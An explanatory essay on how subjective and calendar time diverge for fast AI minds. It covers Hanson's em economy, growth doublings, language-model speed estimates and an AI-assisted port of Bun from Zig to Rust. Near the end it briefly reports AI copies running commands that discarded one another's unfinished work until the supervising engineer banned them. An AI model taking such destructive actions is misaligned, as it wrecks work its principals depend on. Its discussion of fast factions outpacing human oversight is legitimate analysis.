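# Subjective and calendar time in judging how long AI political orders last

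## What are subjective time and calendar time?

Subjective time and calendar time are two measures of how long something lasts, and they diverge when some of the minds involved run on computers. Calendar time is what clocks and dates measure, and it is the same for everyone. Subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind does, expressed as the time a human would need to do it. The two are so close among people that we rarely need to distinguish them. But a program that reasoned a thousand times as fast as a person would do a thousand years of human-speed thinking in one calendar year.

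This makes it hard to say how long a political arrangement among such minds has lasted. Take three AI factions, meaning groups of AI systems that each act together and compete or bargain with the other groups. For ten months they hold one another in check, and then the arrangement breaks down. By the calendar it did not outlive a single annual budget. If the factions think a thousand times as fast as people, it held through more than eight centuries of politics, roughly the distance from the Third Crusade to the present day. Was that a short political order or a long one? (A political order is a lasting arrangement of power and rules among factions or states. It is multipolar when, as in this case, several of them are strong and none dominates.)

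Both counts are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. Subjective time is the relevant measure for whether the factions had long enough to work out a settlement, and calendar time for whether a government had long enough to pass a law.

### The speed-up factor

One number connects the two measures. The speed-up factor, k, is subjective time divided by calendar time, so that

S = kT

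where S is subjective time and T is calendar time. A mind with k = 1 keeps pace with a person. For a month and a year at higher speeds, the formula gives these subjective times:

| Calendar time | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 10 months | 8 years 4 months | 83 years 4 months |
| One year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |

Rearranged as T = S/k, the formula gives the calendar length of a subjective year. At k = 1,000, that is just under nine hours. If a cabinet breaks up on Friday evening and meets again on Sunday evening, about five and a half subjective years pass between the two meetings.

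Some popular illustrations of subjective time are a little inaccurate. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a mind at k = 1,000 gets more than three subjective years out of one day, but a thousand days is about two years and nine months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives two more examples in a passage of his book *Superintelligence*, which the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces. He correctly says that a mind at k = 1,000,000 would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. He also says that a mind at k = 10,000 would watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours, but a fall of one metre takes just under half a second, or about 75 minutes at that speed.

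The factor k can change over time. Suppose the three factions run at k = 10 for the first five months and at k = 1,000 for the other five. Their subjective total is 50 months plus 5,000 months, or about 421 years, with about four of those years in the first half and the rest in the second. A reader given only the subjective total for a period could therefore miss that nearly all the politics happened in its second half.

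Adding copies of a mind is different from speeding it up. A thousand copies at k = 1 do a thousand years of work in a year, but each experiences only one year. For some jobs, copies are nearly as good as speed. Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) gives the example of adding N numbers. One processor needs about N steps, while N processors that add the numbers in pairs, and keep adding the results in pairs, need only about log N. Other jobs are hard to split. A computer plotting the paths of three bodies that pull on one another by gravity has to go step by step, since each position depends on the one before. Haggling seems closer to the three-body problem, because nobody can answer the fourth offer before hearing it. So measuring an order's length in subjective time means counting the thinking that one mind does in sequence, and treating the number of minds as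 a separate quantity.

### Why software can change speed and a brain cannot

A program is a series of steps, and a faster machine runs the same steps in the same order but reaches the result sooner. Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), describes a thought experiment in which tiny probes record everything that happens in a woman's nervous system from birth to death, and engineers later replay her whole mental life as a digital simulation. By adjusting the hardware's clock speed, they can finish the replay in less than an hour or let it run for decades, and the computations are identical. A one-hour replay of an eighty-year life has a k of about 700,000.

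A brain has no setting for its speed. The chemistry and structure of nerve cells fix how fast signals pass between them, and fright or coffee can change the pace only a little. Mogensen, drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, says that signals on circuit boards travel at millions of times the speed of signals between neurons.

That comparison of parts doesn't establish how fast a mind would run, because a computer may need a great many operations to imitate what one neuron does in an instant. Engineers have built systems on both sides of k = 1. At Heidelberg University, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026), in *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, used BrainScaleS-2, a chip with 512 circuits whose voltages follow the equations of a model neuron. They set it to run a thousand times faster than biology and fed a current into a single neuron circuit for one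 millisecond, which corresponds to one second in living tissue. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022), an earlier paper on the same system, attributes the thousandfold speed to the properties of the silicon. This k of 1,000 applies only to single neurons, not to anything resembling a mind.

Larger models have run slower than real time. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that an American and Japanese team ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) gives its speed as about 32 seconds of computing for each second of brain activity. If that figure is right, k is about 1/32, and a calendar year of running would produce about eleven days of mouse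 brain activity. This ratio is a standard measure in the field. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports clock time per second of simulated time, which is 1/k, to compare several simulators and a specialised chip on one model of the fruit fly's brain.

Hanson considers what would follow if somebody did this for a whole human brain and did it fast. He calls the result an em, a working computer emulation of a particular human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines emulation more strictly than simulation. A simulation matches the outputs of the original, while an emulation produces them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions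 well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

No em exists. Zanichelli and colleagues describe comprehensive emulation of mice and humans as still at the proof-of-concept stage, and the hardware obstacle is no longer raw processing power. They estimate that a single modern graphics chip can already calculate fast enough for a mouse brain made of simplified neurons, but such a brain needs one to two terabytes of memory and the chip has 288 gigabytes. The lack of biological data is an even bigger obstacle.

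Existing AI systems are not ems, and k is less precise for them. An em runs the same computation as a brain, so one can find k by timing both. For a system of a different design, one has to ask how long a person would need to do the same work, and the speedup varies with the task. It may be enormous for summarising a contract and modest for something else. Mogensen reports a deeper version of this worry, that there may be no natural unit for an amount of conscious thought. He writes that comparing very different minds may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. A k of 1,000 for an AI faction is best taken as shorthand for "about a thousand times as fast at the kind of thinking that matters here".

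Members of a faction can also run at different speeds. In Hanson's world, as Reason's review explains, ems pay for the hardware and energy that keep them running, faster ems pay more, and retired ems can live cheaply by running very slowly. Hanson thinks fast and slow ems could come into conflict. Using one k for a whole faction is therefore a simplification, and a sensible value is the speed of the members who plan and negotiate.

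### Thinking done and duration felt

Under S = kT, eight centuries of politics need not feel like eight centuries to anyone, although the word "subjective" suggests that they must.

Mogensen distinguishes three kinds of duration that people often conflate in ordinary speech. Objective duration is the time a clock measures. Judged duration is a belief about how much time has passed, and it can be wrong. For example, a person who is in pain for six minutes may be convinced that it was five. Felt duration is the experience of time as passing at some rate. He cites a student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour, and who felt the few seconds before the car stopped as five minutes. One explanation he discusses is that people compare the speed of their thoughts with the speed of events around them, so when their thoughts speed up in an emergency, the world seems to slow down.

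On that account, an em at k = 1,000 might feel time drag whenever it looked at the physical world. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik 2011) quotes a passage in which Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky describe such a case. An uploaded mind that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain, and watches the world through a video camera, would see everything slowed by a factor of a thousand. In a virtual office with other ems of its own speed, the em would notice no such contrast. Mogensen makes the general point that time presumably seems to pass neither fast nor slowly to each kind of mind when it perceives the world in its normal way.

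It is still an open question whether software can feel anything. Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts, in fields including AI research, philosophy and forecasting, about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts' median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 65% chance that they will exist by 2100 and a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030. Estimating how much welfare or suffering ten months of em history would contain requires a view on whether software can feel, and also on whether felt duration is what matters for welfare, which Mogensen doubts.

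We can judge how long a political order lasts without knowing how time feels to its members. A balance of power shifts when one side finds a flaw in the other's defences or drafts an offer that a third party prefers. These things happen once the thinking is done, whether or not anyone felt the time pass. Feelings may still affect conduct, and an em, being a copy of a human, might break a truce out of weariness after three subjective centuries. But the weariness matters through what the em does, and an observer can count broken truces without knowing how the centuries felt.

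### Why only differences in speed matter

Sandberg observes that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. People notice time mostly through how things change relative to one another. Speeding something up therefore means that more of it happens relative to other things, or that it happens before an event it used to follow.

One of his political examples is an empire, which cannot hold together if its army takes longer to reach a rebellious province than the province takes to dig in. The outcome depends on the ratio of these two durations, so it would be the same if both the army and the province became ten times faster. If the province alone became faster, the empire would lose it.

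The figure that matters between two factions is the ratio of their speed-up factors, k. If all three factions go from k = 10 to k = 1,000 together, the ratio between any two stays at 1 and none gains thinking time on the others. To the extent that their dealings consist of thought alone, the same history then happens in a hundredth of the calendar time. If one faction runs at k = 1,000 and its rival at k = 100, the ratio is 10. The faster one has ten subjective years to plan for each one the slower one has, and that alone can upset a balance.

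Much of the world does not speed up with the factions. People stay at k = 1, and Sandberg notes that people discussing faster computation usually take the fixed rate of human activity as their baseline. Even factions that keep pace with one another can all become faster relative to the people watching them.

The choice of clock therefore matters in practice. One hope about powerful AI is that several rival systems would check one another, and that people could use the rivalry by having one faction inspect another's work, trading their support for concessions, or putting safeguards in place while no faction is free to stop them. People need calendar time to do any of this. Sandberg recalls that Bostrom also sorts scenarios of rapid AI progress by how fast the change comes relative to human decisions. In a slow transition society has time for a considered response, and in a fast one events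 move too quickly for people to decide anything. Ten months may be enough to call an emergency summit but is probably too little to negotiate and ratify a treaty. If the treaty needs two years and the factions run at k = 1,000, the balance between them has to last two thousand subjective years before people can rely on it.

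## How can an era of a year or two contain millennia?

Hanson expects an economy of ems to last a year or two by the calendar, but he thinks a typical em would experience that time as several millennia. He argues from economic history that the economy of the next era will grow extremely fast and that the era will end soon. He also argues, from the cost of computing and the needs of working life, that most ems will run about a thousand times as fast as people.

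The pieces fit into one formula. Let D be the doubling time, meaning the calendar time in which an economy doubles its output, and let n be the number of doublings that the era lasts. The era then takes nD years by the calendar, and its length in subjective time is

S = k × n × D

Hanson puts k near 1,000, n near ten, and D somewhere between a few weeks and a few months.

### Eras measured in doublings

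*The Age of Em*, Hanson's talk on his book of the same name, describes the human past as three economies that each grew at a fairly steady rate. The forager economy doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy about every thousand years, and the industrial economy about every fifteen. Foraging lasted around two million years and industry is only a few centuries old, but output doubled roughly seven to ten times in each of the three eras. Hanson therefore expects about ten doublings in the next era, which would multiply output by about a thousand.

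He estimates the next doubling time from the size of past jumps. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 67 times as fast as farming. Dividing fifteen years by these factors gives doubling times of about three and twelve weeks. Ten doublings would take between seven months and a little over two years.

This pattern doesn't explain how an economy could grow so fast, and Hanson has a separate argument for that. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he points out that factories can already double a stock of machines in a few weeks to a few months. Machines need workers, though, and nobody can make workers in a factory, so the economy grows today mainly through innovation. If factories could also turn out a substitute for almost any worker, that limit would go. Economists describe such an economy with the equation

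Y = AK

where Y is yearly output, K is the stock of capital (which now includes the artificial workers) and A is the output that each unit of capital yields. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − δ. This rate stays the same however large K becomes, because the supply of workers grows along with the supply of machines.

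Hanson's evidence for a doubling time of about a month comes from present-day manufacturing. In a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016), Hanson estimates that machine shops and factories need one to three months to produce machines comparable to the ones they contain. He also cites a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He chooses one month as his working figure.

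Ten doublings at one month each take ten months, or about 833 subjective years at k = 1,000. Two full years contain 2,000 subjective years, so "several millennia" is slightly too high. Two calendar years would contain four millennia only at k = 2,000. These figures also apply only to typical ems. A retired em that saved money by running a thousand times slower than a person would experience the two years as less than eighteen hours.

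Hanson declines to predict what would end the era, and n = 10 rests only on the analogy with earlier eras. Growth at that pace could hardly last long in any case, since two years of monthly doubling would multiply output by almost 17 million.

An era in this sense is a period of steady growth, and many political orders can come and go within one, as empires did in the farming era. Hanson's two thousand subjective years are the time available for em politics as a whole, not a forecast of how long any one arrangement would last.

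### Why such fast growth looks slow to an em

An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which would bewilder anyone living at human speed. For an em at k = 1,000, each doubling takes 83 years and four months, or about a human lifetime. With D in years, growth per subjective year is

g = 2^(1/(kD)) − 1

which comes to about 0.8%. People in an economy that doubles every fifteen years see growth of 4.7% a year, so the em would see its economy grow less than a fifth as fast as that. Other doubling times give quite different results:

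| Doubling time | k | Subjective years per doubling | Growth per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years (farming) | 1 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 15 years (industry) | 1 | 15 | 4.7% |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 month | 1,000 | 83 | 0.8% |
| 1 week | 1,000 | 19 | 3.7% |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 2.7 | 29% |

This is why Hanson thinks the em world would seem more stable to its members than ours does to us. An em that learned a trade in its youth could practise it for decades before the tools changed much. Growth would also bring less novelty than the same amount does today, because much of it would consist of more ems and computers, with fewer new inventions.

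The stability depends on the doubling time as well as on speed. At k = 1,000, ems would see the same growth per subjective year as people do today if the economy doubled every five and a half days. Hanson's book allows for doubling times of a month, a week, a day or even less. At one day, ems would see growth of 29% per subjective year, about six times today's rate, and their training would go out of date very quickly.

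### Why about a thousand times human speed

Hanson thinks hardware would allow speeds of up to about a million times human speed, so he needs another reason to expect a typical k near 1,000, and he starts with cost. Because a brain uses an enormous number of slow cells working in parallel, he expects running an em twice as fast to cost about twice as much, over a very wide range of speeds. A subjective year would then cost about the same at any speed in that range. An employer who needs forty subjective years of work would pay about the same whether the work takes forty calendar years or, at k = 1,000, about two weeks.

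Running at high speed lets an em finish its career before its training becomes outdated. Hanson expects em minds to lose flexibility with experience, as human minds do, so an em would train when young and then rely on that training for a subjective century or so. If the economy doubled several times in that period, the training would lose much of its value. A career should therefore fit inside about one doubling. With monthly doubling, a career of a hundred subjective years requires a speed of k = 1,200, which is close to his figure.

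Conversation sets a limit in the other direction. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a reply to one of his critics, Hanson quotes his book's remark that fast ems can notice communication delays across a city. Suppose people in conversation will tolerate a pause of a tenth of a second. At k = 1,000 that pause lasts a ten-thousandth of a second by the clock. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two ems could be 15 kilometres apart and still get prompt answers. At k = 1,000,000 the distance shrinks to 15 metres, and an em could talk comfortably only with others in the same building. Physical travel would be even more tedious. *Book Review* notes that an hour's flight would take about forty subjective days at k = 1,000.

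These reasons explain a typical speed. Hanson expects speeds to vary widely around it, with bosses running faster than their staff, partly because a faster mind can out-think the other side in a negotiation.

Given the point about careers, the subjective length of the era depends less on the growth forecast than it first appears to. If ems choose their speed so that one doubling of the economy holds about a century of work, then kD is about 100, and ten doublings hold about a thousand subjective years whatever the doubling time. If the economy doubled every year instead of every month, ems at k = 100 could fit a career into one doubling, and the era would still contain about a thousand subjective years. But it would last ten calendar years, so people would have much longer to respond to it.

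### How much three eras can tell us

Hanson calls the historical regularities poorly understood and admits that they come from only a few data points. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), an early version of the paper in which he worked out the pattern, shows the difficulty. He fitted two kinds of curve to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. A sum of four exponentials has an average error of 1.8%. A blend of three exponentials, which allows each transition to be sudden or gradual, has an average error of 1.7%. Hanson prefers the blend.

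The two curves describe the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. If the next jump in growth resembles one of the earlier jumps, the blended curve gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, while the sum of exponentials gives 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. So the next doubling time could be anything from nine days to four years. At four years, ten doublings would take four decades.

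Even the number of eras depends on the choice of curve. The sum of four exponentials includes an extra stage between about 1730 and 1903, with a doubling time of 58 years. That stage has only about three doublings, which breaks the rule of seven to ten doublings per era. The blended curve has no such stage, but it gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15, because on that curve the world is still halfway through the change from farming to industry.

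Hanson also checked what the curves would have predicted from data up to 1900. The blended curve gave almost the same industrial doubling time as it does with the full data, but it predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting timing than growth rates. The blended curve implies that if industry had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996.

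The early data are thin as well. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson relied on two population estimates, about ten thousand people in two million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. Those points fit a steady exponential, but two are too few to show whether growth was steady.

Some people doubt that there were distinct eras at all. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* puts the first eight doublings of world output since the year 0 at 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, followed by one of 20 years and a current one that has already lasted more than 20. This looks more like continuous acceleration, with a slowdown since the 1970s, than like a series of periods of steady growth. If growth accelerates continuously, there is no reason to expect it to hold steady for ten doublings and then jump.

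Apart from the slowdown, the choice between the two readings is still open. In the discussion under the forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a commenter who had built a statistical model of continuous acceleration reported that output in 1820 was higher than the model predicted, which favours distinct episodes. They also noted that almost nobody in this literature, including Hanson, states an explicit statistical model against which to judge the fit. Extending Hanson's reasoning, they suggested that the era after the ems might arrive within days and its economy might double in seconds.

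Hanson was more cautious in the abstract of the December 2000 version, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within the next century. That seems about right. The history gives some reason not to dismiss a large jump in growth, but it doesn't show whether output would double in weeks or in years. The case for such fast growth has to rest mostly on the argument about factories.

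### Could output really double every month?

The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague and admirer of Hanson's, calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" in a review for Econlib. He argues that hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way, and that something as simple as zoning law might be enough to prevent it. Minerals and good sites would run short. If ems turned out to be bad at any essential task, people would have to do it at human speed. Caplan also objects to how Hanson weighs evidence. He argues that almost all fantastic claims are false, so this one starts with a probability near zero, and that a 3D printer and a historical extrapolation are far too little evidence to raise it.

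In a later post for Econlib, Caplan went further and said that the world economy would never double in a year, let alone in a month. He accepts that ems would speed up growth, but in *Hanson's Predictions* he takes this to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same reasoning could have ruled out the jumps to farming and to industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, and people eventually got past them. They would have a strong motive to do it again, since a city or nation that cleared the way for ems might quickly come to dominate the world. Caplan replied in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, because larger and faster changes run into more obstacles. Even if ems arrived, he thought one in a million would be a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling.

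Formal models suggest how fast the economy might grow once computers do most human work. In his 2000 paper, Hanson cites his 1998 model, which indicated that output might then double in about a year, or much faster. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses official American tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that machines do all the work, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that the economy reinvests as much as it can. Physical output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. If half the output is reinvested and the rest goes to people, the doubling time is twenty months. The research organisation Forethought tentatively estimates in *The Industrial Explosion* that self-replicating robots built with current physical technology would take on the order of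 a year to double in number, rather than a month or a decade.

These estimates weaken Caplan's claim that the economy could never double in a year, although Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP. They also suggest that Hanson's one-month doubling time is too short for anything like present technology. Copying the machines in one workshop takes less time than copying the mines, power stations and chip factories that the workshop depends on. Binder expects better technology to shorten the doubling time considerably, but doesn't say by how much.

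He also answers the worry that some tasks will still need people. If one task in twenty does, workers who lose their other jobs can move to it, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. By then, he expects, engineers will probably have automated the remaining tasks too. But twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings, so if those tasks could not be automated by then, growth would slow before reaching half of Hanson's ten doublings. The effect of law is harder to calculate. Binder thinks that regulation would slow the build-out but that stopping it everywhere would be very difficult, because any country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer.

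Slower growth would lengthen the era in both calendar and subjective time. If Binder's yearly doubling is right and k is still 1,000, ten doublings take ten calendar years, or ten thousand subjective years for the ems. The economy would grow 0.07% per subjective year, the same rate as in the farming era. If Caplan is right about bottlenecks, change would be slower still. In an economy that doubled every ten years, an em at k = 1,000 would wait ten thousand subjective years for a single doubling.

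### What survives if ordinary AI comes first

Some readers had the opposite complaint, that the age of em would be too short to matter. They expected ems to speed up research so much that ordinary AI (software that people design or train rather than copy from a brain) would follow within hours. One could imagine a million brilliant em researchers, each working a million times as fast as a human.

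Hanson again replies by counting economic doublings. Experienced AI researchers had told him that their field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, which implied that the whole distance would take two to four centuries. At fifteen years per doubling, three centuries contain twenty doublings. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain. Hanson assumes that AI research would speed up roughly in step with the rest of the economy, so at one doubling a month, the remaining research would take ten months. With a full career inside each doubling, the age of em would last at least ten subjective centuries.

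He was also sceptical about the million fast researchers. They would cost as much to run as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. Adding researchers tends to increase progress less than proportionately. Even if ems doubled the pace of AI research relative to other kinds of innovation, five doublings and five subjective centuries would remain.

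The reply is reasonable if ordinary AI was centuries away, but that now looks wrong. Alexander's *Book Review* had already criticised the estimate in 2016, complaining that Hanson had relied on informal conversations and set aside surveys in which AI researchers typically expected human-level AI in less than fifty years. As far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists when emulation might be possible. Ten years later, Binder reports that AI systems have begun to find original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading companies have largely stopped writing their own code, though he adds that these systems are still not close to doing everything a skilled employee can. But scientists have yet to fully emulate even a mouse, so it would be surprising if ems came first.

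Much of the argument also applies to AIs that aren't ems. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson applies the growth mechanism to any artificial intelligence as capable as a human, since the mechanism requires only a substitute for workers that factories can produce. The formula S = k × n × D and the calculation of growth per subjective year work for any fast mind, and signals take the same time to cross a city whatever kind of mind sends them.

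The case for k near 1,000 is weaker without ems. Hanson's rule that twice the speed costs twice as much depends on how brains are built, and other designs may have quite different costs. The career argument depends on minds that grow inflexible with age. Developers can retrain or replace an AI system when its knowledge goes out of date, so it doesn't need a century-long career. Without that constraint, the speed of AI systems need not depend on the doubling time of the economy, and Hanson's minimum of ten subjective centuries no longer follows.

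The em world's stability is also in doubt. For simplicity, Hanson treats ems as black boxes that their owners can copy, erase, speed up or slow down but cannot edit, so the minds stay much the same while the economy grows around them. Developers can improve AI systems directly, and Forethought expects AI to improve faster than physical industry. It expects AI algorithms to double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology perhaps every one to four years. At k = 1,000, a yearly doubling would still seem very slow, but AI systems that did the research themselves might greatly shorten the doubling time. A faction could then see almost no change in its factories over a subjective century, yet face rivals far more capable than those it first made a deal with.

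## How fast do AI systems think compared with people?

If ordinary AI comes before ems, the speed-up factor that matters is the one for systems like today's language models. This factor is harder to estimate because a language model, unlike an em, has no human original to compare it with. It produces text one token at a time (a token is a short chunk, on average about three quarters of an English word), and we have to choose which human activity to compare that speed with.

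One can compare the rate at which the model produces text with the rate at which people speak or write, compare its running time on a task with the time a skilled person needs, or add up the work of all the copies that run at once. For one software project that finished in May 2026, these methods give values of k from about 8 to about 220.

### Text produced per second

A person speaking English at an ordinary pace says about 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the testing company Artificial Analysis's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists output speeds of 45 to 49 tokens a second, about fourteen times the pace of speech. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which compiles such figures, lists several faster models. The last column of the table gives each model's score on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. The company sometimes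 revises that index, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Tokens per second | k against speech | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max effort) | 45 to 71 | 14 to 21 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 29 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 143 | 43 | 56 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 1,067 | 320 | 31 |
| Celeris-1 | about 1,500 | 450 | 6 |

The two fastest models in the table are also by far the weakest, so getting a k in the hundreds today means accepting a far less capable system. Smaller gains are possible without that loss of capability. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 normally produces 52.8 tokens a second and has a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that speed, which would give it a k of about 40.

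These numbers depend on the model and on the machines and software that run it. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 54 tokens a second in October and 45 in November, and got 71 in another measurement. The developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models, report that one deployment of DeepSeek V3.2 reached 230 tokens a second with their software, more than four times what most providers achieve with the same model. Makers can also advertise higher speeds than independent tracking finds. AI := Driven (2026) reports that Inception advertised 1,009 tokens a second for its Mercury 2 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while independent tracking found about 655. Compared with human speech, the tracked speed gives a k of 200 instead of 300.

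The choice of human baseline is a bigger problem. A model that produces 50 tokens a second has a k of 15 compared with speech, 56 compared with someone typing at 40 words a minute, and about 1,100 compared with a professional who drafts a thousand finished words in an eight-hour day. The last figure is roughly Hanson's factor of a thousand, reached by changing only the human baseline.

None of these baselines is clearly right, because the amount of text produced doesn't measure the amount of thinking. A person may think for an hour and write one line, while a model may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning that lead nowhere. Mercury 2 is even harder to compare because it is a diffusion model, which drafts many words together and then refines them. Its high output therefore doesn't mean that it takes correspondingly more reasoning steps in sequence.

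Astra is an example of how little we can learn from text speed. Users can set it to one of five effort levels, which control how much it reasons before it answers. Its output speed is almost the same at all five, so comparing it with speech gives about the same k for each. But an average test task takes it 3.1 minutes at the lowest level and 19.2 minutes at the highest. Most of the gain in ability comes by the "high" level. Going from "high" to "max" increases the time per task from 8 minutes to 19.2 and adds two points on the index.

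Output speed doesn't include the wait before an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* defines it as the tokens per second that arrive once the model has started to send text. At maximum effort, Astra takes about 200 seconds to start its answer. If it reasons at 45 tokens a second during that time, it produces about 9,000 tokens, which a person would need 45 minutes to say aloud. This counts as 45 minutes of thinking only if a person would have needed 45 minutes to answer the question. If a person could have answered in three minutes, the model was no faster.

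### Running time on a task

Timing a person and a model on the same task avoids much of this trouble, because only finished work counts. It is also closer to the definition of subjective time as the time a human would need.

The time a model takes is easy to measure. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task at maximum effort, while the median for comparable models is 12.6 minutes. Calculating k also requires knowing how long a skilled person would take to do the same tasks. If a person would take two hours, Astra's k would be about 6, and if a person would take eight hours, it would be 25. The calculation makes sense only for tasks that the model gets right, because a wrong answer produced in three minutes isn't equivalent to two hours of thought, even if a person would have spent two hours on the problem.

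METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a well-known "time horizon" for leading models, which measures the length of the tasks they can complete, not their speed. It works out how long skilled people take over various tasks, then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours, but the model itself might take ten minutes or two days. When horizons lengthen, models can complete longer tasks, but k may not have changed.

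### The Bun port

We have both a machine time and an estimated human time for the project mentioned at the start. Bun runs software written in JavaScript. Until this year, its own code was 535,496 lines in a language called Zig. Jarred Sumner, who co-founded Bun and now works at Anthropic, wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. In July 2026, he described on Bun's blog how he had done it in eleven days that May.

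Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out work to copies of the model in a loop. Typically one copy wrote some code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. By the end, the Rust version of Bun passed the whole test suite on all six platforms that Bun supports. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the same by hand.

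The copies produced 690 million tokens in total. The table is based on the assumptions that a working year is 2,000 hours and that the port ran day and night.

| What the comparison counts | Human side | Port | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, against one person speaking | 6.6 years without a pause | 11 days | about 220 |
| Total labour | 3 engineer-years | 11 days | about 100 |
| Time until the result arrives | 1 year | 11 days | about 33 |
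| Hours at work until the result arrives | 2,000 hours | 264 hours | about 8 |

The values of 220 and 100 measure how much the copies did together, so they are unsuitable as speeds. The gap between 33 and 8 comes from evenings, weekends and holidays. The figure of 8 is better for judging how quickly the system thinks while it is thinking, and 33 is better for judging how far it would get while a human institution dealt with the same problem, because the institution's staff stop work at night.

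Even these figures may overstate the AI's speed. Nobody had three engineers do the work for comparison, and the estimate of a year comes from an employee of the company that sells the model. The estimate isn't outlandish, since Anthropic, admittedly no more neutral, says that migrations of this kind used to take several years. Sumner merged the new code after eleven days, but he didn't yet trust it enough to release it, and the team later fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. The job also suited the method unusually well, because the old code specified exactly what the new code had to do and the test suite made over a million automatic checks. An AI faction would have no comparable way to test whether a rival would keep its word.

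### Why a thousand copies are not one fast mind

A thousand copies working for a day match one mind thinking for a thousand days only if no part of the job depends on the result of another part. Sandberg explains this limit in terms of a job's critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Extra processors can speed up the rest of the job but not that chain.

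Amdahl's law, which he cites, turns this into a formula. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among N workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95% of a job can be divided among copies of an AI system, a thousand copies finish it about 19.6 times as fast as one copy would. Even a million copies would not reach 20 times, because the 5% that can't be divided would take up nearly all the time. Getting past that limit requires running each copy faster or finding a method that needs fewer steps in sequence.

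The Bun port had both kinds of work. Translating files was easy to share out, and at the peak the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, the million or so lines the port added would have taken about thirteen hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the writing actually took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about twelve hours. The other eight days or so went mostly on getting the program to run and pass its tests, along with a lot of clean-up.

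Each of those stages had to wait for an earlier one. Before any translation could start, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should map onto Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. He then tried the method on three files before using it on all 1,448. None of the translated code worked at first. Parts of it had circular dependencies, and the compiler reported its roughly 16,000 errors only after the copies had resolved them. Sixty-four copies could work on the errors at the same time, but they could not start on the tests until the program ran.

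The copies also got in each other's way. Two minutes into the main translation, some of them began running commands that set aside or discarded the others' unfinished work. Sumner could not give each copy its own workspace because the disk was too small, so he banned the commands and divided the copies among four workspaces. Several times, one slow search froze the disk for minutes.

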